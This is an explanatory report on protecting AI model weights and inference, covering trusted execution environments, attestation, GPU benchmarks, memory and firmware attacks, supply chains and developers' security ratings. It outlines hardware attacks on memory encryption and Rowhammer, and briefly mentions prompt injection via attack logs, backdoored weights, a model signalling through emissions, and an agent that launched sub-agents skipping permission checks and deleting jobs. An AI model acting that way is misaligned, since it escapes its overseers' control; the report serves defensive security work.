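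OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security teams only after the break-in. Applying to such programmes in advance seems worthwhile, but organisations shouldn't depend on them. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, argues that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, so he has a stake in its advice, but Hugging Face reached the same conclusion.

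Before an incident, a team that wants this option has to choose an open-weight model, check that its copy is genuine, get enough hardware to run it, and test it on old attack logs. The logs are untrusted text, written partly by the attacker, so a model that reads them could be misled by a prompt injection. It should therefore run in a sandbox without internet access or working credentials.

Even a good model may not be able to reconstruct everything. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked the same as real malware. The rebuild required copies the company could trust, so a response plan should include making such copies, storing them where an intruder can't change them, and practising a rebuild.

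## What can hardware prove about the model it runs?

Sandboxes and access rules don't restrict the company that owns a server, because it controls the operating system underneath them. Some chips can keep even the owner's software out of a program's memory and can sign a statement of which code they loaded. This protection now slows the system only slightly if engineers tune it well. But the signed statement is evidence only about the code, not the model's behavior. Researchers with physical access to a server have also forged such a statement using less than $1,000 of equipment.

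### Three parties with reasons for distrust

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to summarise patients' notes. One company owns the model and another owns the data centre that runs it. The hospital wants to keep its notes private. The model's owner wants to stop anyone from stealing or sabotaging the weights. The data-centre operator has to protect its machines from malicious code that its customers might bring. Guo and Tomlinson, citing an NVIDIA white paper, call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma".

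Encryption in storage and in transit doesn't protect data while the server is using it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that prompts, answers, the key-value cache and the weights are then unencrypted in the server's memory and on the links between its chips. Anyone who controls the operating system, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder, could copy them.

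In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the operating system never receives, and blocks other software from reading that memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as current designs that protect a whole virtual machine.

The operator still runs the hypervisor, the software that shares the hardware among virtual machines. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's hardware gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key and detects tampering by the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can shut the virtual machine down at any time. A TEE therefore protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

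The operator gains the least from this arrangement. It can still isolate the virtual machine from the rest of the server, but it can no longer look inside for malware or misuse. The hospital and the model's owner also need protection from each other, since a program inside the TEE could secretly send the notes to the model's owner. They can agree beforehand on which program to use, but they need a way to confirm the server is running it.

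### How attestation works

Attestation provides that confirmation. The hospital and the model's owner first inspect the inference software and record the hashes of the versions they approve. The model's owner then checks the server before releasing the weights:

1. The owner sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's hardware has already computed hashes of its firmware and of the software it loaded at launch. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
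3. The processor puts the measurements and the random number into a report, together with a public key that the program inside the TEE has just created. It signs the report with a key that comes from a secret inside the chip.
4. The owner checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked them. It also checks the random number, which an old report wouldn't contain.
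5. The owner compares the measurements with the approved values.
6. If everything matches, the owner uses the public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the weights. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it and load the model.

The hospital can make the same check before it sends any notes.

Both still have to trust the chip maker, which designed the TEE and certifies its keys. InfoQ (2025) cites a commenter who warned that the manufacturer could share access to the keys, willingly or under compulsion. They also have to trust whoever inspected the software and approved its hashes, and any service they use to check the reports. Microsoft's cloud offers a convenient checking service, but it is less useful to customers who mainly want protection from Microsoft.

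### Known code, unknown behaviour

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular code. If that code also checks the hash of the weights, the report can show which model is running. Customers of closed models could then check this instead of taking the company's word for it.

Attestation can show which model a server is running, but not whether that model behaves well. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the weights would have the same hash on every server, and each server would produce a valid report. A model that gives dangerous advice or obeys a prompt injection would pass in the same way. People have to test the model to find such problems, and attestation can then show that a server is running the model they tested.

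Measurements taken at launch also don't reveal what happens later. If an attacker broke into the inference software through a memory error like the one in vLLM, the report could still match the approved values. The TEE would make the intruder harder to catch, because the operator's monitoring tools couldn't inspect what runs inside it. An observer could also learn something from the size and timing of encrypted messages.

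### Joining the processor to the accelerator

LLMs run mostly on accelerators, so protecting the central processor alone isn't enough. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerators that most developers use.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a GPU proves its identity. Each chip leaves the factory with a permanent identity key. It creates a separate signing key from its internal secret and measurements of its firmware. Software then verifies a chain of five certificates, checks NVIDIA's servers for revocations, and examines the GPU's signed report. If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

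The processor and the GPU exchange data through shared memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts everything it puts there and the receiver decrypts it. Blackwell GPUs, the NVIDIA generation that Asad and Grunseid tested, also encrypt the data they send each other. The hospital needs a report from the processor as well as from each GPU, because a genuine GPU offers little protection if the program controlling it runs on an unprotected processor.

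### How much slower is a protected model?

In 2024, RAND judged that trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AI chips weren't yet ready for production. Newer measurements suggest that speed may no longer be a serious obstacle, at least on one server.

Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, from the Blackwell generation. They ran each test with protection on and off and kept the rest of the setup the same. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym team, ran similar tests on an older H100 chip in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Both studies used Intel's TDX to protect the processor.

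| Model | Chips | Setting | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Modified software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Four B200s | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | The same | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 32 requests at once, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
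| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight B200s | Prompts of about 4,000 tokens | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight B200s | Prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 5 requests a second | 17% |

The table shows the drop in the server's tokens per second with protection on, as a percentage of its unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues give the H100 losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed instead. In their tests, the first token also took 22% longer to arrive from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen.

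Much of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer to send when protection is on. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the server sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands and sending it as one.

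Standard software also made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the processor, which caused the large loss for Qwen3-8B. Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of this loss by moving the copying to a separate thread. A service that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need about 103 with a 3% loss, but more than 150 with the loss they measured on standard software. An operator should therefore check its software before deciding that protection is too expensive.

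Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows the model, and better software can't remove this slowdown. It is greatest while the GPUs process the prompt, so it matters less when the answer is long. Using fewer GPUs also reduces it. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs at 94% of its speed on eight, and protection slowed it about half as much.

Training involves much more traffic between GPUs. A 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer to train with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. The paper's summary figure of 10% to 13% leaves out the 8-bit result.

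The two studies used different software, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went, so the difference between the results doesn't show that Blackwell itself is more efficient. Both studies ran each model on a single server. Protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, which makes it harder to spread a model over several servers, and neither study measured that effect. Neither study tested whether the protection prevents unauthorized access. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so independent tests on Blackwell would be valuable.

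### What outsiders can inspect at Apple and Google

Apple and Google both use attestation to protect requests that phones and other devices send to AI models in their data centres. Apple gives outsiders more ways to check its software than Google does.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need more computing power than the user's device has. In its 2024 announcement, Apple said that devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software. It promised to publish the software and record its measurements in an append-only log. Under this design, Apple couldn't secretly run a different version of the software for one user, because the user's device would refuse to send data to a server running an unlisted version.

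Apple has also released the source code of key components and a research environment for running the server software on a Mac. Researchers can use the environment to check the log, start a release in a virtual machine, and modify and debug the software, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

The research environment doesn't let anyone examine a real server. Apple provides some evidence about its operations in *SOC 3* (2026), a report involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young. It covers the controls over Apple's provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026.

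Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the service relies on an AMD-based TEE to isolate memory from the host. Google describes the TPU platform as hardened, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". It says that only attested programs run on these machines, that administrators can't access those programs, and that the machines verify each other before exchanging data.

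The main outside evidence for these claims is *Public Report* (NCC Group, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, and an open-source library that sets up encrypted connections between attested programs. The review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps.

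Anyone with a suitable Mac can keep checking Apple's new releases, whereas NCC Group's review describes Google's system as it was in 2025. Both systems protect well against a rogue administrator, but less well against a dishonest company. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so no separate chip maker vouches for the hardware. Google relies on AMD for part of its system, but not for the TPUs that run the model.

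### Cheap attacks on memory encryption

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat its TEE. Keysight (2025) describes two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used devices costing $50 to $1,000 to defeat memory encryption and attestation on servers with DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to servers with newer DDR5 memory. The paper says that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost at about $170,000.

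The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A remote attacker would struggle to get both kinds of access, but the data-centre operator already has them and is one of the parties a TEE is supposed to keep out.

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, even though Intel's checks rated the machines as fully up to date. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running inside a TEE. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a GPU in another computer, while their programs ran without any protection. On an AMD machine, they extracted secret signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

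If an attacker used a forged report against the hospital's supplier, the random number, signature and measurements would all look correct. The model's owner would then send the key to its weights to the attacker.

The weakness exists because server processors always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the encryption with an update, so existing processors will remain vulnerable.

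In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A customer might reasonably accept this if a trustworthy cloud company guards the servers. It is much less acceptable to a developer that installs its weights on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the machine.

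Guards can't prevent every attack on a TEE, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Another 2026 study claims that a malicious cloud host could infer data from inside Intel's protected virtual machines by observing their effects on shared hardware such as caches. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that programmers can prevent this by following its advice on side channels.

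### Proving who manages a machine

Until better chips arrive, customers can try to accept attestation reports only from machines in well-guarded buildings. Sakurai explains that ordinary attestation doesn't show which organisation manages a machine. An attacker could therefore send a report from a server at home while claiming to be a major cloud company.

Several newer methods try to close this gap:

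- AMD lets cloud companies use signing keys that identify the company as well as the hardware.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an organisation sign a certificate for each machine it owns, but they work only with Intel's TEEs.
- Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses similar certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In tests on Intel machines, its prototype added about five milliseconds to each check. Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware because no production version was available.

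TEE Anchor matches the processor's unique identifier against a certificate from the organisation. A key that an attacker extracts from their own server wouldn't help them, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different processor.

These methods prove that an organisation registered a processor, but not that the organisation has honest guards and good locks. The organisation also has to revoke the certificate promptly if it sells the machine. The hospital would therefore still depend on the data-centre operator, though mainly for physical security and careful records. That is better than trusting every administrator and all the software on the server.

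### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect weights from the most capable states, so their draft has to cover physical attacks. It requires accelerators to protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, intercepts data between chips or attacks the hardware itself. The table compares some of its requirements with what NVIDIA's chips offer.

| Requirement in the draft | Current position |
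|---|---|
| Each accelerator can prove its identity and firmware | NVIDIA's GPUs have identity keys and attestation |
| Accelerators encrypt the data they exchange | Blackwell can do this |
| The accelerator decides which memory the host can read | Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE |
| The accelerator runs only signed code | Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to verify code |
| The chip resists or detects physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its data | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |
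| Nobody can combine approved operations to leak data | Current chips have no mechanism for this |

TEE.fail showed why it is risky for an accelerator to rely on the processor that controls it. The attack got past the attestation of NVIDIA's chip without breaking the chip, by forging the report from the Intel processor that was supposed to be controlling it. An accelerator that protected its own memory and checked its own code would remove that dependence.

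The last requirement in the table is difficult to meet because operations that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, the accelerator might need one operation that copies data within its memory and another that sends results to the host. A compromised host that could run them in any order might copy the weights into the memory reserved for results and then send them out.

The draft suggests two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could allow only approved sequences of operations, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does without relying on the main processor. Alternatively, developers could combine small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. Developers could do this without the chip maker's help, but it might complicate their software. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either approach would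 be practical for training, inference and research on a model's inner workings.

A developer can't add new hardware security features after the chip maker has settled the design, so companies that want SL5 protection need to persuade chip makers to include these features during planning.

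## What if the firmware, the memory or the building is compromised?

A server's security software depends on hardware and firmware that it can't fully inspect. An attacker who alters either one can read or change a model while the software seems to run normally. Any operator can afford some defences, such as keeping management controllers on a separate network. Others, such as shielding a building against electronic eavesdropping, make sense only for developers that expect attacks from the most capable states.

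### Software beneath the operating system

Firmware is software stored on a hardware device to start it up and control it. When someone turns on a server, UEFI, the firmware on the motherboard, prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Network cards, storage controllers and GPUs run their own firmware.

Servers in AI data centres also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the motherboard. An administrator can use it to restart a crashed server from another city, change its startup settings or install new firmware, even when the operating system isn't running.

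Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Firmware starts before the operating system and has more control over the machine, so malicious code there can evade most security software. It can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that leaked passwords, gave attackers full remote access or let them move from the controller into the server.

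An attacker who rents a whole server may also have enough access to alter its UEFI firmware, and the altered firmware would still be there for the next customer. Cloud companies that rent out whole servers therefore need to check or rewrite the firmware between customers.

Secure boot protects the startup process with a chain of signature checks:

1. A part of the hardware that nobody can change after manufacture, called the root of trust, checks the signature on the first piece of firmware.
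2. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece.
3. Each piece checks the one after it until the operating system has loaded. If a check fails, the startup stops.

With signed updates, a device applies the same test to new firmware before installing it. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues explain that firmware implements the chip's other protections, so an attacker who changed it could turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

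Signed firmware has the same weaknesses as a signed model, including stolen keys and old versions with known flaws. The hardware should block rollbacks to earlier versions.

The BMCs need a separate network that neither the internet nor customers' programs can reach. The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), recommends giving this network the highest level of protection, because an intrusion there can spread through a whole cluster.

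Separation doesn't stop someone who has taken over an administrator's account. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a "zero trust" design, which checks the identity and permissions behind every request, including requests from inside the network. They also recommend a hardware root of trust to protect against UEFI attacks, but they propose nothing specific to BMCs.

### Data left behind by other programs

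Accelerator memory can leak data even if the firmware is genuine. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast area for data in current use. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected.

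On one AMD GPU running a model with 7 billion parameters, the flaw leaked about 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same GPU, and the victim had to be using an open model that the attacker could also obtain.

Apple fixed the flaw in its M3 and A17 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still appeared vulnerable when Sorensen and Khlaaf retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination issued a fix to its customers. AMD created an operating mode that prevents programs from running in parallel and clears data between them, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD's bulletin on a related leak, describes a mode in the same words. Administrators have to turn that mode on, and AMD expects it to reduce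 performance when several programs would otherwise share the GPU.

Similar flaws have continued to appear. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes one that exposed data in the GPU's much larger main memory. Linux has mitigated that flaw since kernel version 6.10. AMD (2026) listed another flaw in May, this one in how its firmware cleans up shared registers (small storage locations inside the processor). A dedicated GPU avoids most of this risk if the operator clears it thoroughly before the next customer uses it.

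### Memory errors that an attacker can cause

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU.

They attacked four sections of memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and produced eight bit flips. They then let an attacker's program and a victim's image-recognition model take turns on the card. A single bit flip reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 model from 80% to 0.02%. The accuracy of the other four models they tested fell to about 0.1% or lower.

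One flipped bit can do this much damage because it can change a weight's scale. A 16-bit weight has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precise value. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655 and dominate the others in the calculation. Flips in the fraction hardly changed accuracy.

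The experiment didn't include language models. They use similar number formats, so an enormous weight could plausibly ruin their answers too.

The fix was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory system can find and repair errors. On the A6000, ECC used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which is why many systems leave it off by default.

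The threat became more serious in 2026. *GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory a GPU program can access, which could lead to control of the whole computer, even with only one tenant. ECC blocked that attack, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC.

GPUThor caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. It worked on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three may produce a wrong value without warning. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

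With error correction (ECC) on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error disables the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. An attacker could therefore keep the GPU out of service for as much as a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained full administrator rights on the host computer.

NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Updating the driver alone doesn't solve the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. "Limit" is the safer word, since Lin and colleagues report one takeover that worked with the IOMMU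 on. That takeover depended on a rare triple flip, and their more common method needed the IOMMU to be off.

Researchers found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100. So far, the danger has been demonstrated only for models on certain workstation cards. But some newer memory corrects errors internally, which could hide flips from both researchers and operators. A more lasting fix would be memory that counts how often programs access each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip, but that requires new hardware.

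### Is the chip faulty, or has someone tampered with it?

Unreported calculation errors from faulty chips, known as silent data corruption, need different checks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. ECC can't catch these calculation errors because it protects stored bits, not arithmetic.

An operator can find such chips by running calculations with known answers on them, before first use and at intervals afterwards. It can also repeat some of the real work on a second chip and compare the results. Google combines hardware screening, software checks and redundancy. Repeating everything would double the computing, so most operators can realistically check only a sample. The NIST draft gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how large that sample should be.

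These tests are less reliable against a deliberate attacker, who can design a change that stays hidden during them.

| Check | Faulty chip | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations with known answers | Finds many repeatable faults | Misses a change that needs a secret trigger |
| Repeating work on a second chip | Works unless both have the same defect | Works unless the attacker altered both |
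| Counting memory errors | Reveals failing memory | A sudden rise may reveal Rowhammer |
| Comparing weights in memory with a trusted hash | Finds altered weights, but not wrong arithmetic | Finds altered weights, but not wrong arithmetic |
| Firmware attestation | Doesn't detect faulty circuits | Finds altered firmware, but not altered circuits |

Error counts also have limits. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. Triple bit flips that ECC misses don't appear in the records of uncorrectable errors.

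When a check finds errors, their pattern can suggest the cause. An ordinary defect usually affects only one chip, so the errors stop when the operator moves the job to another. If the errors follow one customer's program from machine to machine, an attack is more likely. An operator that suspects an attack should save the logs before restarting anything.

### Parts from other companies

An attacker may be able to tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe the global supply chain as concentrated, poorly secured and strained by intense demand. They warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, steal designs or prepare sabotage.

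Counterfeit parts are a related problem, though the usual motive is money. A dishonest seller might relabel a used or inferior component as new, and it could fail early or lack security features. An accelerator's built-in identity key helps detect fake chips, because they can't produce a valid certificate from the manufacturer. The key offers little protection if someone altered the chip's design before the manufacturer installed the key.

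Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers check their suppliers as well as the parts. The draft calls for a list of every direct supplier, what it provides and how critical that is. Developers would buy from approved manufacturers, screen people who work on critical components and put the same security terms in subcontractors' contracts. They would also use several suppliers where possible, so that compromising one would expose less of the system. Using several suppliers is realistic for network encryption devices but much harder for AI accelerators, which few companies make. Buyers of scarce chips also have little power to demand stricter terms.

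Developers should then inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They should also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a flaw that affects every chip of one design, but poorly for finding alterations to only a few chips. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 accelerators, an attacker has altered ten of them, and the developer inspects 200 at random. Even if inspection always recognised an altered chip, the developer would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of them.

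Inspection isn't very reliable either. An X-ray may reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but a small change among the billions of transistors inside a chip is much harder to see. Electrical tests can confirm that a chip does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. The draft gives no figures for how often inspection finds tampering, so developers should treat a passed inspection as modest evidence that the hardware hasn't been tampered with.

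The draft suggests the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for some parts, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts. Otherwise, a developer has to trust the chip maker and use other controls, such as limits on outgoing data, to contain the damage if that trust is misplaced.

### A building designed to keep spies out

The SL5 draft bases its physical measures on US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. It requires every machine that can reach protected information to be in a Red Zone. Areas with no network path to that information are Black Zones, and one building can contain both.

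A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and its sensors must detect anyone who gets in. People enter through two interlocking doors with a small space between them, which stops someone from slipping in behind an employee. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. The draft calls for shielding around the Red Zone and separate power conditioning, because electricity use can leak information too. Machines that handle the most sensitive weights also need shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send out messages, and a strict limit on network traffic wouldn't stop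 that.

Wherever cables from the weight enclaves leave the Red Zone, they need to run through hardened pipes with alarms that detect interference. The government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft also requires it for encrypted traffic.

Under the two-person rule, at least two people with the highest clearance must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Everyone else, including repair staff from suppliers, needs a constant escort. This arrangement makes it harder for one insider to fit a server with a device like the cheap equipment researchers used to defeat memory encryption. The rule may be expensive, though, because hardware fails often and each repair inside the zone would need cleared staff.

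These costs are justified mainly when defending against RAND's highest class of attacker, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Criminals are more likely to bribe an employee or exploit unpatched software than to analyse radio signals from outside a building. Even a state will probably choose the easiest route, so a developer with poorly protected servers should secure them before paying for shielded racks.

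Thiergart and colleagues suggest adjusting the measures to what a developer wants to protect. Soundproof walls, for example, help protect research ideas that people discuss aloud but do little to protect terabytes of weights.

Developers have to plan most of this years ahead. Shielding is part of a building's structure, the fences and controlled areas around it affect the choice of site, and vetting enough staff takes time. Some important details are still undecided, including how much shielding the racks need and whether distributed Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems. A company that starts building now may have to guess at these details, but waiting for answers could mean missing the draft's target of 2028 or 2029.

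### Gaps in data-centre standards

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including NIST SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced models for a single owner. It found that many of their controls still apply, but that the standards weren't designed for AI training.

Many of these standards assume that operators can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators, over connections that have no points where security tools could examine it. Monitoring tools used in ordinary offices may also be too slow for this much data.

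The standards also include too little about checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save to resume training after a failure. An attacker can steal a checkpoint to get a copy of the model, or alter one to corrupt the rest of the training run. Stopping training to investigate a suspected attack wastes expensive computing time, so operators need to decide beforehand when they would do it.

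Few of the standards recommend adequate protection against electronic emissions, which have mostly been a concern for classified sites. Other gaps include management networks, firmware and hardware suppliers.

Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to a proven one. Thiergart and colleagues do this by basing their draft on SP 800-53. NIST's own draft for AI data centres is voluntary, but in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version may become part of government purchasing requirements, as earlier NIST publications have. A contract that required only the NIST document would not cover the building or the supply chain.

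## How secure are the leading developers, and who checks?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep their model weights from most criminals, but a capable state that made a serious effort could probably steal them. A more precise assessment is hard because the companies mostly set their own security requirements and outsiders rarely get to inspect the results. Governments now demand published plans and incident reports, but the first audits required by a US state don't start until 2028.

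### The reported ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level that should stop criminal groups and insiders. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter disclosed the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

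Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders can't see many SL3 measures, such as limits on how many people can copy the weights or a requirement that a second engineer approve changes to sensitive code. Reviewers could therefore miss a control that works well, making the rating too low, or give credit for one that is documented but not practiced, making it too high.

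Even a company that fully met SL3 couldn't count on stopping a state's skilled hackers, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rating. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect their models, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3 and that defending against China would take much more.

### What Anthropic says it can't stop

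Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, counts the security of model weights among the company's defences against misaligned models. Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own ASL-3 standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, explains that ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and corporate spies. It does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that combine previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

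SL3 is also meant to stop insiders. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it aims to stop, which might put it just below SL3 even if everything else worked perfectly.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to model weights, hardware login keys and a rule that servers run only approved programs. The public version omits caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. Omitting them keeps useful information from attackers but also means readers can't tell whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data applies everywhere.

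Anthropic expects security to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which gives attackers better tools. And as Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Developers might overlook this last effect if they treat defences against distillation as separate from the security of their weights.

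Anthropic also can't see everything that its own staff and models do. In one case, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the deletion was an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive machines.

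### What the companies promise

Most large developers have published frameworks that set out how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on securing model weights in 11 of these frameworks. The table compares three of them.

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should stop |
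|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "High" or "Critical" rating for chemical and biological weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement | No specific class |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Dangerous ability in weapons, hacking or manipulation (SL2); greatly accelerating AI research (SL3); fully automating it (SL4) | The attacker that RAND matches to each level |

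Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the easiest to check because it uses RAND's security levels. It recommends them for the whole industry because one company's security achieves much less if rivals leave similar models exposed. SL2 now looks low for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, since a thief could use it to break into other companies. The accounts of the December reviews don't give a level for Google.

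OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is stricter as written. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard, which the framework didn't define. OpenAI later said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for hacking. If the reported rating is right, a state could probably defeat the security protecting that model. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

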